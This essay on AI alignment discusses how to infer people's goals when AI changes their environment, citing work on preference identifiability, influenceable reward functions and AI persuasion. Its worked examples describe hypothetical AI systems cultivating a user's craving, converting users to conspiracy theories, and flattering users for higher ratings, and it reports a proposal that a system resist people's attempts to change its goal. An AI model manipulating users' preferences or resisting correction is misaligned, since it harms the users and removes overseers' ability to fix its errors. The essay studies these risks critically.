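Researchers in ecological rationality usually take a person's goals as given and ask how well a heuristic achieves them. A developer who wants to build an assistant based on this approach has to distinguish the goal from the heuristic, which is hard as long as both lead to the same choices.

An employer might always hire whoever sends the most carefully tailored letter. Perhaps she wants the letters themselves, because she enjoys reading them or thinks applicants owe her the courtesy, or perhaps she wants able workers and uses letters as a cue. Before language models, either motive would lead to the same choices. Once she has heard that anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, she will keep choosing by letter if she wants the letters themselves, but if she wants ability, she will look for other evidence of it.

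Employers on Freelancer.com came to rely on letters much less, which suggests that many of them had wanted ability. But there are other readings besides these two.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Before AI | After AI, once she has heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letters | Picks the letter she likes best | Best letter | Best letter |
| Able workers | Picks whoever seems ablest on current evidence | Best letter | Best work history |
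| Able workers | Follows letters out of habit | Best letter | Best letter |
| Weak workers | Always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants | Best letter | Best work history |

An employer who loves letters and one who only follows them out of habit make the same choices in both periods, but only the first is getting what she wants. An employer's choices alone can't rule out the last row, even though it seems absurd because nobody hires people hoping they will fail.

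### Why watching her isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They divide a person into two parts. Her reward function, R, says how much she wants each outcome. Her planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all her skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the result, a policy π that says what she would do in every situation:

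π = p(R)

Inferring both p and R from π is like recovering two numbers from their product. Any goal is compatible with the employer's behaviour, because some planner produces exactly that behaviour whatever the goal is. So even an observer who knew everything she would ever do, including after AI arrives, could not rule out any goal.

In this field, regret is how far a result falls short of the best achievable one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does, its regret under some goal would be at least half the worst possible. A system that knows nothing about the planner can't rule out that goal.

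Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and three very short ones always fit:

- She wants nothing, and has a fixed habit for every situation.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, each act for its own sake.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always does what she wants least.

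A program that already contains her behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of these, but a believable account has to contain much more. In one set of experiments, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A full account of a buyer would have to include how strongly such numbers sway her, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

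A preference for simplicity therefore leads to useless explanations. It also can't separate a believable explanation from one that reverses both the goal and the planner, because the reversal adds almost nothing to the program's length. For example, the explanation that an employer wants able workers and chooses sensibly is about as simple as the explanation that the employer wants weak workers and always chooses the opposite of what they want.

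The result holds only for programming languages that are reasonable in a sense the paper defines, because someone could invent a language in which the true account is the shortest. The claim that believable accounts are more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with themselves, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

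But people guess each other's goals all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, which the paper calls normative assumptions. In the employer's case, even the weak assumption that people who pay for work usually want it done well rules out the last row of the table and the three short explanations. The theorem shows that a developer has to supply some such assumption because more data won't provide it. It doesn't show that a good assumption is always hard to find.

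An appendix to the paper gives a poker example. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob is playing confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that the odds favour her. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the two cards. Her call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. In practice, someone who wanted to know which goal she had would watch how she plays when she can see Bob's cards.

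### What a second environment adds

An observer who already knows how a person turns goals into choices can learn a lot by changing the situation and watching again. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed this for inferring rewards from the behaviour of an agent that always acts optimally. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square called x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, that lies along some of the shortest paths, and the observer can't tell which from this maze. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that it likes y as well. In a further maze, it goes to y if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows roughly how much it likes each.

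They also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which the largest reward was 10. The best of 1,300 attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze still got at least one square wrong by more than 5, on average.

An experimenter who can set up any situation she likes needs surprisingly few. She first offers direct choices to find the outcomes the agent likes best and least. Then she compares every other outcome with a gamble that gives the worst outcome with probability α and the best one otherwise. At the α where the agent doesn't mind which it gets,

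value = α × worst + (1 - α) × best

If an employer is equally happy with a competent worker and with a gamble that has a 30% chance of a hopeless worker and a 70% chance of a brilliant one, then a competent worker is worth 0.7 on a scale where a hopeless worker is worth 0 and a brilliant one is worth 1. Each time the employer chooses between a competent worker and a gamble of this kind, the answer halves the range in which that value can lie, so ten answers fix it to within about a thousandth.

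Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents who, like real people, don't always choose the best option. These agents choose an option more often the better it is, as in the formula behind reward models. They showed that an observer who sees such an agent in only one environment can't separate what an action is worth in itself from what it leads to. Observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

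The employer has exactly this ambiguity, because she may value the letter itself or the work that tends to follow it. Let e be what a tailored letter is worth to her in itself, w what good work is worth, and k how much a tailored letter raises the chance of good work. If P is the probability that she picks a tailored application over a generic one, a simple version of the model is

ln(P / (1 - P)) = e + k × w

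Suppose, using invented numbers, that k was 0.2 before AI and she picked the tailored application 80% of the time. The left-hand side is then about 1.39. She may care only about letters (e is 1.39 and w is 0), only about good work (e is 0 and w is 6.9), or about some mixture. After AI, k is 0, leaving only e. If she still picks the tailored application 80% of the time, she likes letters for themselves. If she picks it half the time, she only wanted good work. If she picks it 60% of the time, she wanted some of each, with e at 0.41 and w at 4.9.

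But this works only if the employer knows that k has fallen to 0. An employer who cares only about good work, but still believes a tailored letter raises the chance of it by about 6 percentage points, would also pick the tailored application 60% of the time. A developer who assumed she was fully informed would conclude that she has a taste for tailored letters and would keep catering to it.

The weight that real employers still gave to tailored letters in 2024 could reflect either slow learning or a taste for tailoring. It should keep shrinking if employers are still learning, and level off if it is a taste. To find out sooner, researchers could tell employers that letters no longer predict good work, show them each applicant's score on a supervised skills test, and see whether they choose an applicant with a high score and a dull letter or one with a low score and a charming letter.

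Cao and colleagues connect their work to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of using models fitted to past behaviour to predict the effects of new policies. People change how they decide when a policy changes, so the fitted patterns change too. Predicting behaviour in a new setting requires knowing what people want. Cao and colleagues' method can infer this only if the observer already knows how a person makes choices, including how random those choices are. Amin and Singh's method requires the person to choose optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observing more environments can resolve the ambiguity about what optimal agents want, but not about what people want if they may be irrational in unknown ways.

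### Company and coin tosses

The same equation applies to a person who likes talking to a warm chatbot. Here e is her enjoyment of the conversation, w is how much she values having a friend who helps when she needs it, and k is how much warmth raises the chance of finding one. Most users know that a chatbot won't drive them to hospital, so k should be near 0 and any remaining preference for warmth should be enjoyment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people still found the warm versions more engaging after four weeks, though by less than at the start. A company could reasonably cite this as evidence that warmth is part of what its users want.

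This inference assumes that people's choices follow what they know, an assumption that may be weakest for companionship. If De Freitas is right that AI companions activate an innate attachment system, people's apparent enjoyment may partly be the old heuristic still operating.

There is also no agreed measure of success. Employers and researchers can both accept that a five-star job is better than a failed one, but a lonely person may want comfort tonight, more friends next year, or both, and choosing a chatbot doesn't show how she would trade one for the other. A fairer test would give the same person several weeks with a human correspondent and several with a chatbot, show her how lonely she had been during each, and let her choose which to continue. If she picked the human, we could reasonably conclude that warmth had been a proxy for something else. If she knowingly picked the chatbot,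 a developer would need a strong normative assumption to overrule her, although she might just be choosing what takes less effort.

There may be no fixed goal to find where risk is involved. Amin and Singh's method relies on gambles, but Walasek and Stewart found that people's answers to gambles depend on which other gambles they have seen. A developer can't assume both that people have a stable attitude to losses and that they follow the standard decision rule.

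Changing the rule, for example by assuming that people judge sums by their rank, could keep the goal fixed. But that goal may contain very little, perhaps only that a person prefers more money to less. That is enough for an assistant to accept a long series of favourable coin tosses, if its owner can afford the losses along the way, but not to decide how much of her pension should go into shares. The owner may have no answer to that until she sees a list of funds, and the list may then affect her answer.

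Attitudes to delay are closer to the employer's case, because a guarantee of payment changes the environment in a known way. If a person believes the guarantee, any discount she still applies to the payment should reflect her dislike of waiting rather than doubt that she will be paid.

### Values that take shape in a setting

Comparing a person's choices in two environments also assumes that she wants the same thing in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explicitly assumes that two experts in different environments share one reward function. If AI changed what the employer wants as well as what she can learn from letters, e and w would each have one value before the change and another after it, and two observations would not be enough to determine all four values.

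According to a researcher who replied to Wei Dai's 2018 post, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has pointed out that people's preferences are specific to their society's current equilibrium. An equilibrium is, roughly, an arrangement in which each person's behaviour makes sense given everyone else's. Someone may want a degree because employers ask for one, and want to answer messages within the hour because all her friends do. If the employers and friends stopped, she might stop wanting these things too, without having been mistaken at any point.

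The researcher meant preferences that people would endorse today, and left open whether something deeper stays the same. Often something does. The student wants the degree as a means to a good job, so her case fits the view that only means are relative to an environment. But some wants depend on an environment without being a means to anything else. A woman who grew up among musicians may love playing the cello for its own sake, and might have loved something else if she had grown up among sailors.

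Dai went further in the discussion below his post, where he suggested that people's values make sense only in a small region of possible situations and behave more or less at random outside it. He didn't think it right to treat that random behaviour as what someone really values.

One reader objected that values can't be wrong about themselves. An image classifier can be wrong because there is a fact about what each image shows, but a person's values are the standard by which anyone would judge them. He added that he would expect to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, not to rank them at random. If someone then persuaded him to prefer one, they would probably have changed his beliefs about it, not his values.

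Dai said he had no definitive answer, but he thought some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child in familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one she has because a cosmic ray once hit her brain. A value that comes from extending her habits at random to a strange new situation looks more like the one caused by the cosmic ray. He also suggested that people value things in their mental picture of physical reality rather than physical reality itself, and that they can't form this picture when a situation is too alien.

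In the last suggestion, he concedes more than he may have intended. If a person's picture of the situation is wrong, she lacks information or understanding, but her values may be intact. The shopper is in this position, and the remedy is to help her see the situation correctly. To support his stronger claim, Dai needs cases in which people understand a new situation well and still have no settled view of it. Researchers could look for such cases by explaining a situation fully, asking for judgments, and checking whether the answers depend on trivial things such as question order. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order did change how people assessed their own values. If the answers settle as people learn more, they probably reflect a stable goal, but if they don't settle, any preference a system reports is made up.

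Another person in the discussion thought there was nothing to solve, because if people can never recognise the situations in which their values go wrong, there is no hope, and if they can, their complete values are immune to the problem. But people recognise some mistakes only afterwards. Someone may agree at forty that she spent too much of her twenties on an app, and by then a system trained on what she wanted in her twenties will have served her badly for years.

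If values do form in response to the setting, a system that controls the setting can move its own target. Armstrong and Mindermann give a mild example, in which a system shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They also show why such a system may prefer to change people. Imagine a companion app that can either leave a user's wants alone or cultivate a craving for the app. Leaving her alone scores 0.50 by the goals she has now. The craving would reduce that to 0.48, but the app could satisfy the craving completely, for a score of 1.00. If the system gives a probability of only 5% to the idea that the craving would be her real goal, cultivating it has an expected score of

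0.05 × 1.00 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.506

That is slightly more than 0.50, so the system would cultivate the craving. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the craving being easy to satisfy and doing little harm as judged by the user's old goals. But it gives even a developer who accepts that people's values change a reason not to define the target as whatever the user later wants.

### Rational by the evidence she has

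Ecological rationality, in its usual form, counts a rule as rational to the degree that it succeeds in its environment. Oddly, this means the shopper becomes less rational on the day the fake reviews arrive, although she is doing what she did the day before and has no way of knowing that they are fake. Philosophers call such a standard externalist because it depends on facts outside the person's view. Thorstad (2026), in *Ecological rationality without externalism*, develops an account that keeps rationality relative to the environment but isn't externalist, and applies it to people caught in poverty traps. His earlier *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* defended theories of this family against the charge that they make rationality too sensitive to context.

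Thorstad's book *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024), about how people with limited time and ability should look for answers, suggests what such a standard could look like. In a reply to critics on the online forum Syndicate, which hosted a symposium on the book, he says that a person's reasons depend on her total evidence, not on her beliefs or on the facts. In his view, she acts rationally if she does what is best by those reasons and does it in response to them.

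Under this standard, an employer who relied on letters in December 2022 could be fully rational, because she had little evidence that the letters had changed. By 2024 she would have seen many well-tailored letters and probably read about ChatGPT. If she still gave letters their old weight, she would be less rational, even if she sincerely believed in them, because the standard depends on her evidence, not her beliefs. An employer who stopped reading letters on a whim in 2022 would have made the right choice by luck.

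Judging people's choices by the evidence they had is fairer to them, but it makes a poor alignment target. Suppose a shopping assistant has detected fake reviews and its owner hasn't. If it made the choice that is rational on her evidence, it would buy the kettle with the most reviews. It would do better to use its own evidence to pursue her goal, but her rationality alone doesn't reveal that goal. The standard is more useful for choosing training data. Choices people make after getting good evidence of a change should reveal more about their goals than their earlier choices, provided they took the evidence in.

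It also matters what "best" means. In his book, Thorstad judges inquiry by whether it produces the most good overall. In the same symposium, the philosopher Z Quanbeck objects that this standard seems to forbid people to read celebrity gossip when they could be finding out how to help others. He would also count people as rational in an important sense if their inquiries serve their own goals, their wellbeing or the accuracy of their beliefs. Thorstad replies that recognizing more kinds of rationality wouldn't reduce the demands. A developer who says that an assistant should do what its owner would rationally want must decide whether that means what serves the owner's goals or what is best for everyone.

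Whether a way of making judgments counts as a bias can also depend on the environment. Armstrong and Mindermann treat anchoring as a bias, while Thorstad argues that starting from a number and adjusting it is often a sensible way to save effort. A shop's usual price is a much better starting point for judging what a product is worth than an arbitrary social security number. Two developers who disagreed about how much of a buyer's anchoring was reasonable could infer different goals from the same purchases.

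### When evolution explains a value

Other philosophers ask whether people's goals are worth serving at all. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example in which a person believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone once gave her a pill to make her believe it. The belief may still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat values the same way. Natural selection shaped what people value by favouring whatever helped their ancestors to reproduce, and it had no tendency to favour what is right. So the fact that people hold a value is no evidence that it is correct.

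Some of these arguments concern a single value, such as the wish to see wrongdoers suffer or the habit of putting one's own species first, while the most ambitious concern all values. If one of those succeeded, there would be no alignment target that anyone could know. A developer couldn't avoid this problem by telling an AI system to follow whichever moral theory is true, because that decision is itself a value judgment. Dale and Saad don't claim that such an argument succeeds, and they consider arguments this broad the least plausible kind. But they argue that a developer who takes them even somewhat seriously has to decide what to do about them.

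An evolutionary explanation counts against a value here, but it often counts in favour of a heuristic, which only has to work. The story about blackbirds makes the urge to switch to a smaller, sooner reward look sensible, because the urge presumably got the birds more food. The same kind of story makes people's dislike of outsiders look suspect, because a moral judgment is supposed to be right, and helping one's ancestors to survive doesn't make an attitude fair. Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether researchers could recover people's goals by asking what their apparent errors would have achieved in ancestral environments. They think this would be extremely difficult and would require people's goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

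One reply is that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do, and explaining where a rule of etiquette came from doesn't debunk it. The philosopher Sharon Street concludes from her own debunking argument that moral facts depend on attitudes in this way, which would seem to protect a system that serves what people value. Dale and Saad answer that the protection is incomplete. On one such view, moral facts depend on the attitudes people would keep if they reflected with full information. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong might drop that belief on learning how evolution produced it, in which case the belief would fail by her own standards.

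Having an assistant give people what they prefer doesn't avoid the problem, since people may prefer to have values that are consistent with the evidence. A system that combines many people's preferences also needs a rule about whose to count, and an evolved bias may have shaped that rule. Dale and Saad suggest that if people exclude digital minds only because their ancestors never had to cooperate with any, the same argument may undermine that exclusion.

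Debunking arguments don't depend on AI changing anyone's surroundings, but they are relevant here because a capable AI system could come across them after training and revise the values it had learned. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the arguments from its training data, because their premises are scattered throughout human writing. Learning from human behaviour wouldn't be enough either, since experts disagree about the arguments and most other people have never thought about them.

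They recommend that a system err on the side of changing its values too little, and that people be able to correct it. If a system wrongly keeps a value, someone can usually fix the mistake later, but a powerful system that wrongly abandoned one could do permanent damage. They suggest that one way to build in this caution would be a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. They admit that this suits situations where waiting is safe, unlike driving on a motorway.

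Their caution is about values, and a developer who applied it to cues would do harm. An assistant that was as reluctant to stop trusting review counts as to abandon its owner's values would keep buying bad kettles. So a developer who takes their advice still has to work out which things a system has learned are goals and which are only ways of reaching them.

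## What a target that survives such changes would need

To keep an assistant from following cues that no longer work, a developer has to give it something else to serve or a way to notice that the cues have failed. Researchers have made at least six kinds of proposal that could help, mostly with other problems in mind. Hiring and companionship are useful test cases for these proposals because an employer can eventually find out whether a worker was good, while a lonely person has no comparable result to check.

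### Asking people again

The obvious remedy is to ask people to choose again after the setting has changed. This would have worked fairly well for the hypothetical hiring assistant, because by 2024 employers were giving tailored letters much less weight.

Those employers had changed their minds about letters without any help from the assistant, but users of a companion app form their opinion of it while talking to it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more in the end than encouraging her to eat well. Alice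 would end up truly satisfied, and would say so if asked, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

In the usual mathematical model of an AI system's task, each action changes the world and earns a score from one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world, and the same person may score the same action differently in different cognitive states. The developer therefore has to decide which θ to use for scoring each step before adding up the scores.

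In one example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. He rates being shown them at -100 before he believes and +100 afterwards. If the system is scored by his opinion at each moment, it loses 100 points the first time and gains 100 every time after that. Its total is positive by the third step, so the best policy is to convert him and keep him converted.

No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the developer has to decide which set to favor. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making that decision. The right-hand column of the table applies their analysis to a companion app.

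| Whose judgement counts | What a companion app might do |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Cultivate a craving that it can then satisfy |
| The user at the end | The same, however she felt along the way |
| The user at the start | Hold her to what she wanted in a lonely month |
| The user as she would have become without the app | Ignore any good change that the app itself brought about |
| The user at each moment, as long as her preferences develop as they would have without the app | Say very little, since most good conversations might change her |
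| The user now, with no thought for later | Flatter her tonight |
| One version of the user that the developer considers the right one | Serve the developer's idea of her |
| Every version of the user, none of whom may be worse off than if the app did nothing | Nothing, unless all the versions agree |

A system that counts only a person's original wishes can serve that person badly, even though it would seem to gain nothing by changing those wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

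Making the system plan only for the next moment doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait does well under such short-term planning because users stop trusting the recommendations only later. Planning further ahead takes that loss of trust into account, but it also makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile, such as converting users to conspiracy theories.

The last row is Carroll and colleagues' proposal. An AI that follows it can't harm any version of the person by that version's own standards, but in the conspiracy example the only option that qualifies is doing nothing. Hiring is easier because an employer who loves letters and one who wants able workers would both accept an able worker who writes well, so an assistant could often find someone to recommend. A companion app would have to satisfy both a user who has come to depend on it and a possible version of her who thinks any evening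 with a chatbot is wasted.

These toy examples prove that each target can fail, but not that it often does. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows exactly how every version of the person would score everything. This strengthens their case, because the difficulty remains even when there is nothing left to learn about the person. They note that the scores alone don't show which influence is acceptable, since the same scores can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome, such as a user learning to love opera. Still, they take some comfort from the fact that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

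### How far a conversation moves people

If AI systems could hardly change anyone's mind, a developer could ask people again and take their answers at face value. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments were about British policy. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

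| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points of agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| The debaters again, after coaching on the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight paid hours, and they could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised almost 15p more per person than canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity.

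AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the groups of persuaders, persuasion correlated strongly with the number of claims, and more strongly than with the number of accurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why, but one explanation they offer is that people use the number of arguments to judge the strength of a case. That would have been reasonable when each argument took somebody time to find. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

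The researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. A developer who asked for opinions right after the AI conversation would have recorded a shift nearly seven times as large as the one that lasted.

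The researchers had told the AI to persuade, and opinions about policy may be easier or harder to change than what someone wants from a friend. But the fading suggests waiting to ask people again until they have been away from the system for a while. An employer could judge the assistant's picks some months into the job. Users of a companion app rarely spend months away from it, and daily conversation may renew an effect that would otherwise fade.

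### Governing how preferences change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that AI systems will influence what people want, whatever their developers intend. They think developers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their model arranges a person's preferences in layers, from short-term wants at the bottom up through practical goals, commitments tied to her identity, and values. It also tracks her beliefs and separates what the system does from how designers have arranged the interaction. The system's objective is to improve her wellbeing, which it can only estimate, within five constraints.

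- It should not set the layers of her preferences against one another.
- She should still approve of how things went when she looks back.
- It should not move her preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
- The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

For hiring, the constraint on beliefs matters most. An assistant that displayed tailoring scores prominently would encourage employers to think that tailoring was still informative. Kanwal and Tran require only that the system not make such errors worse, but they add that it may help correct them where the evidence is good. In their earlier research, students changed their preferences about how to learn after someone corrected their mistaken theories of learning.

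For companionship, the limit on influence matters more. Kanwal and Tran measure influence against a baseline, such as how the user's preferences would have developed with minimal intervention:

gap at time t = distance between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under the baseline

The sum of the gaps over time must stay under one limit, and each single gap must stay under another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the app a user would want two hours of a chatbot's company each week, and that the app raises this by another half hour every week. After eight weeks, the latest gap is 4 hours and the total is 18. A regulator could limit either.

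The formula's ceiling limits how large the gap is at any one time, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on how quickly preferences may shift. The ceiling would therefore let an app create the largest permitted gap on the first day. Because the formula compares expected preferences, it might also show no gap for an app that was equally likely to make someone crave it or shun it. The constraint about looking back has the same weakness as judging by the user's preferences at the end, since an app that had changed her enough would win her approval, so it needs the other constraints alongside it.

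With a budget of zero and inaction as the baseline, the limit on influence is very close to one of the eight targets that Carroll and colleagues found too restrictive. What the limit allows therefore depends on the size of the budget and the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave both open, along with how to measure the layers and the distance between preferences, and say that these are partly moral decisions. They also accept that a baseline of leaving people alone is wrong for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. Until these choices are settled, a company that picked its own baseline and budget could probably make almost any app comply.

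### Idealised judgement

A developer might instead try to serve what a person would want if she were better informed, calmer and free from manipulation. In 2018 Wei Dai described an extreme version, in which simulated people live in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment with others for company. Nobody could manipulate them, and nothing strange would happen before they were ready. An AI system would take these idealised people's considered values as its ultimate goal. Since nobody can run such simulations, the system would start by learning from real people instead, and stop relying on them once it could work out the idealised values for itself.

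Another researcher replied that he would often trust real people in a situation over idealised ones reasoning about it from afar. He mentioned the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he let someone waterboard him. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, answered that if someone thinks an experience would improve her judgement, her idealised self can choose to have it. The other researcher then withdrew his objection, because Dai's idea had been to let people have new experiences at their own pace.

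Christiano granted that idealising a person can also go wrong. The idealised person might conclude that she was living in a simulation and act differently because of it. Dai had pointed out that she might look after her own interests instead of those of the real person she was meant to represent. The ideal setting is also unfamiliar to her, and in some ways stranger than a website full of fake reviews, because her judgement evolved and developed in places where bodies got tired and decisions had consequences for the person making them.

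In the hiring case this hardly matters, because the developer needs to idealise very little. Once an employer sees how accurately tailored letters have recently predicted good work, her informed choice will probably settle what she wants. In the companionship case, idealisation may remove the loneliness that makes someone want a chatbot. Dai's simulated people have a supportive environment and plenty of company, so they aren't lonely and would be judging a chatbot at midnight as people who don't need one. In Christiano's reply, the idealised person can experience loneliness for a while. But somebody then has to decide how much of it she needs before her opinion counts, and different amounts could lead to different answers.

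Reflection can also go wrong on its own. One reader told Dai that he trusted instinct more, because a grand theory may call for killing a class of people even though it feels wrong. Dai replied that instincts come from a narrow range of experience. If a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed conscious, he wouldn't expect anyone to know by instinct whether it was all right to switch the game off. He later suggested that reflection and instinct should check each other, which is sensible but leaves open what to do when they disagree.

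Protecting the idealised goal creates a more practical danger. Dai thought the system should resist real people's attempts to change that goal, because they might already be corrupt. If the developer had made a mistake in the idealisation, nobody could then correct it. In the same discussion, Christiano suggested gentler measures, including AI systems that help people clarify what they want and better default settings on technologies that could manipulate them, neither of which requires defining an ideal observer.

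### Standards for roles, and agreements

People expect a good accountant to do what accountants should do, and seldom ask her to infer their deepest preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should likewise aim to meet the standards for their roles. On its view, preferences can't be the foundation because they change, conflict between contexts, and are constructed from people's reasons and values. A system with a narrow job should meet the standards for that job, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards.

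A standard can survive the failure of a cue if it specifies the purpose of the job instead of the method. A recruiter who knows that covering letters have become uninformative and still ranks applicants by them is doing the job badly, whatever her client's habits. A standard that said "read every covering letter with care" would fail once the letters became uninformative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach would also give applicants a say. A target based only on employers' choices, or even on their goals, leaves out the capable newcomer with no work history, who might want a short skills test and a rule about what help she may use.

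The role of a companion chatbot is much harder to name. A therapist should usually help a client reach the point where she no longer needs therapy, but an entertainer has no such duty. Friends should be honest and should turn up when it matters, though a chatbot can't turn up. All these standards developed among people whose time was limited, and some may exist only because it was. No friend has ever been available at every hour for years, so nobody has had to work out how such a friend should behave. New standards will take time to settle, and until then companies will be acting on their own.

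Negotiating every decision would be too slow. Under a proposal called resource-rational contractualism, an AI system would instead estimate what the people concerned would agree to, putting in effort in proportion to the stakes. It would use a simple rule for routine cases and a more laborious method, such as simulating the negotiation, for unusual or important ones. A hiring assistant might let applicants correct their grammar with AI without further thought, but consult employers and workers before ranking people by a new kind of test.

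The simple rules in that scheme are heuristics too. "People would agree to whatever is customary" is a fair guess where customs grew out of long dealings between the people they affect, but a poor one on an app where a product team shapes the customs to keep users talking. The system would need to notice that its rule had stopped working, so it would face the original problem itself.

### Keeping cues reliable

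The target could also stay as it is while somebody repairs the setting. If tailored letters became informative again, an assistant trained in 2022 would once more serve employers reasonably well.

In Spence's theory, a cue works because it is harder for less able people to produce. Charging a fee for each application wouldn't restore this difference, since everybody would pay the same amount, and the fee would mostly show who was keen. A short supervised task would do better, because an able programmer finishes it more easily. It would also take up honest applicants' time, which would be hardest on those with several jobs or small children.

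Nobody can make a chatbot's attention scarce in the same way, though a regulator could forbid some false cues, such as an invented sick father or a plea not to log off. Another option is to limit AI to human speed and length. When Hackenburg and colleagues did this in the persuasion study, AI's advantage over the coached debaters vanished. If people do judge a case by the number of arguments, the limit brought that number closer to what it used to mean. But people also felt that they had learned less, by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, so a limit that protects a cue can remove useful information as well as misleading information.

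Teaching people new rules is less intrusive. The rule "ignore the letter and look at past work" is easy to learn and follow when the site displays past work. A warning alone may achieve little, as with the hint in the stock-market games. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Most users of companion apps already know they are talking to a program, so it is not clear what new rule to teach them.

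The main weakness of this proposal is that somebody has to control the setting, have a reason to protect its users, and keep ahead of people who profit from faking the cue. Freelancer.com controlled its own market and still launched a tool that made tailoring easy to fake.

### Caution in unfamiliar situations

An assistant that can tell when it isn't equipped to handle a situation could stop and ask, or choose an action that is easy to undo, but recognizing such situations is the hard part.

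The simplest detector compares new inputs with the training data. Before ChatGPT, proposals on Freelancer.com had an average tailoring score of 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 3. A proposal that scores 12 is a little over two standard deviations above that average, which is unusual but not alarming, since some people always wrote very good proposals. Averaging a batch makes the change easier to detect. The average of 100 proposals would normally vary by only about 0.3, and the later average of 7.5 is more than seven times that far above the old one. A detector that tracked the average across the whole market would have picked up the change, but one that checked each proposal separately would have let most of them through.

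Even the better detector would miss a change in what a cue means. If AI-written reviews left the distribution of review counts across products unchanged, the inputs would look normal, so the assistant would have to check results. In the kettle example, the validity of review counts fell from 80% to 50%. The developer could afford to test 25 pairs of kettles and raise an alarm if the cue was right in fewer than 17. By the binomial formula, this test would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time and miss the change about 5% of the time.

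Checking letters would take more data, because they were already a weaker cue. Each extra point of tailoring used to raise the chance of a five-star finish by 1.7 percentage points. By a rough calculation, if about half of all jobs ended with five stars, an analyst would need results from nearly 900 completed jobs to distinguish that effect from zero with reasonable confidence. Freelancer.com has that many results, but a single employer never will, so an assistant that learns only from its own client can't run the check.

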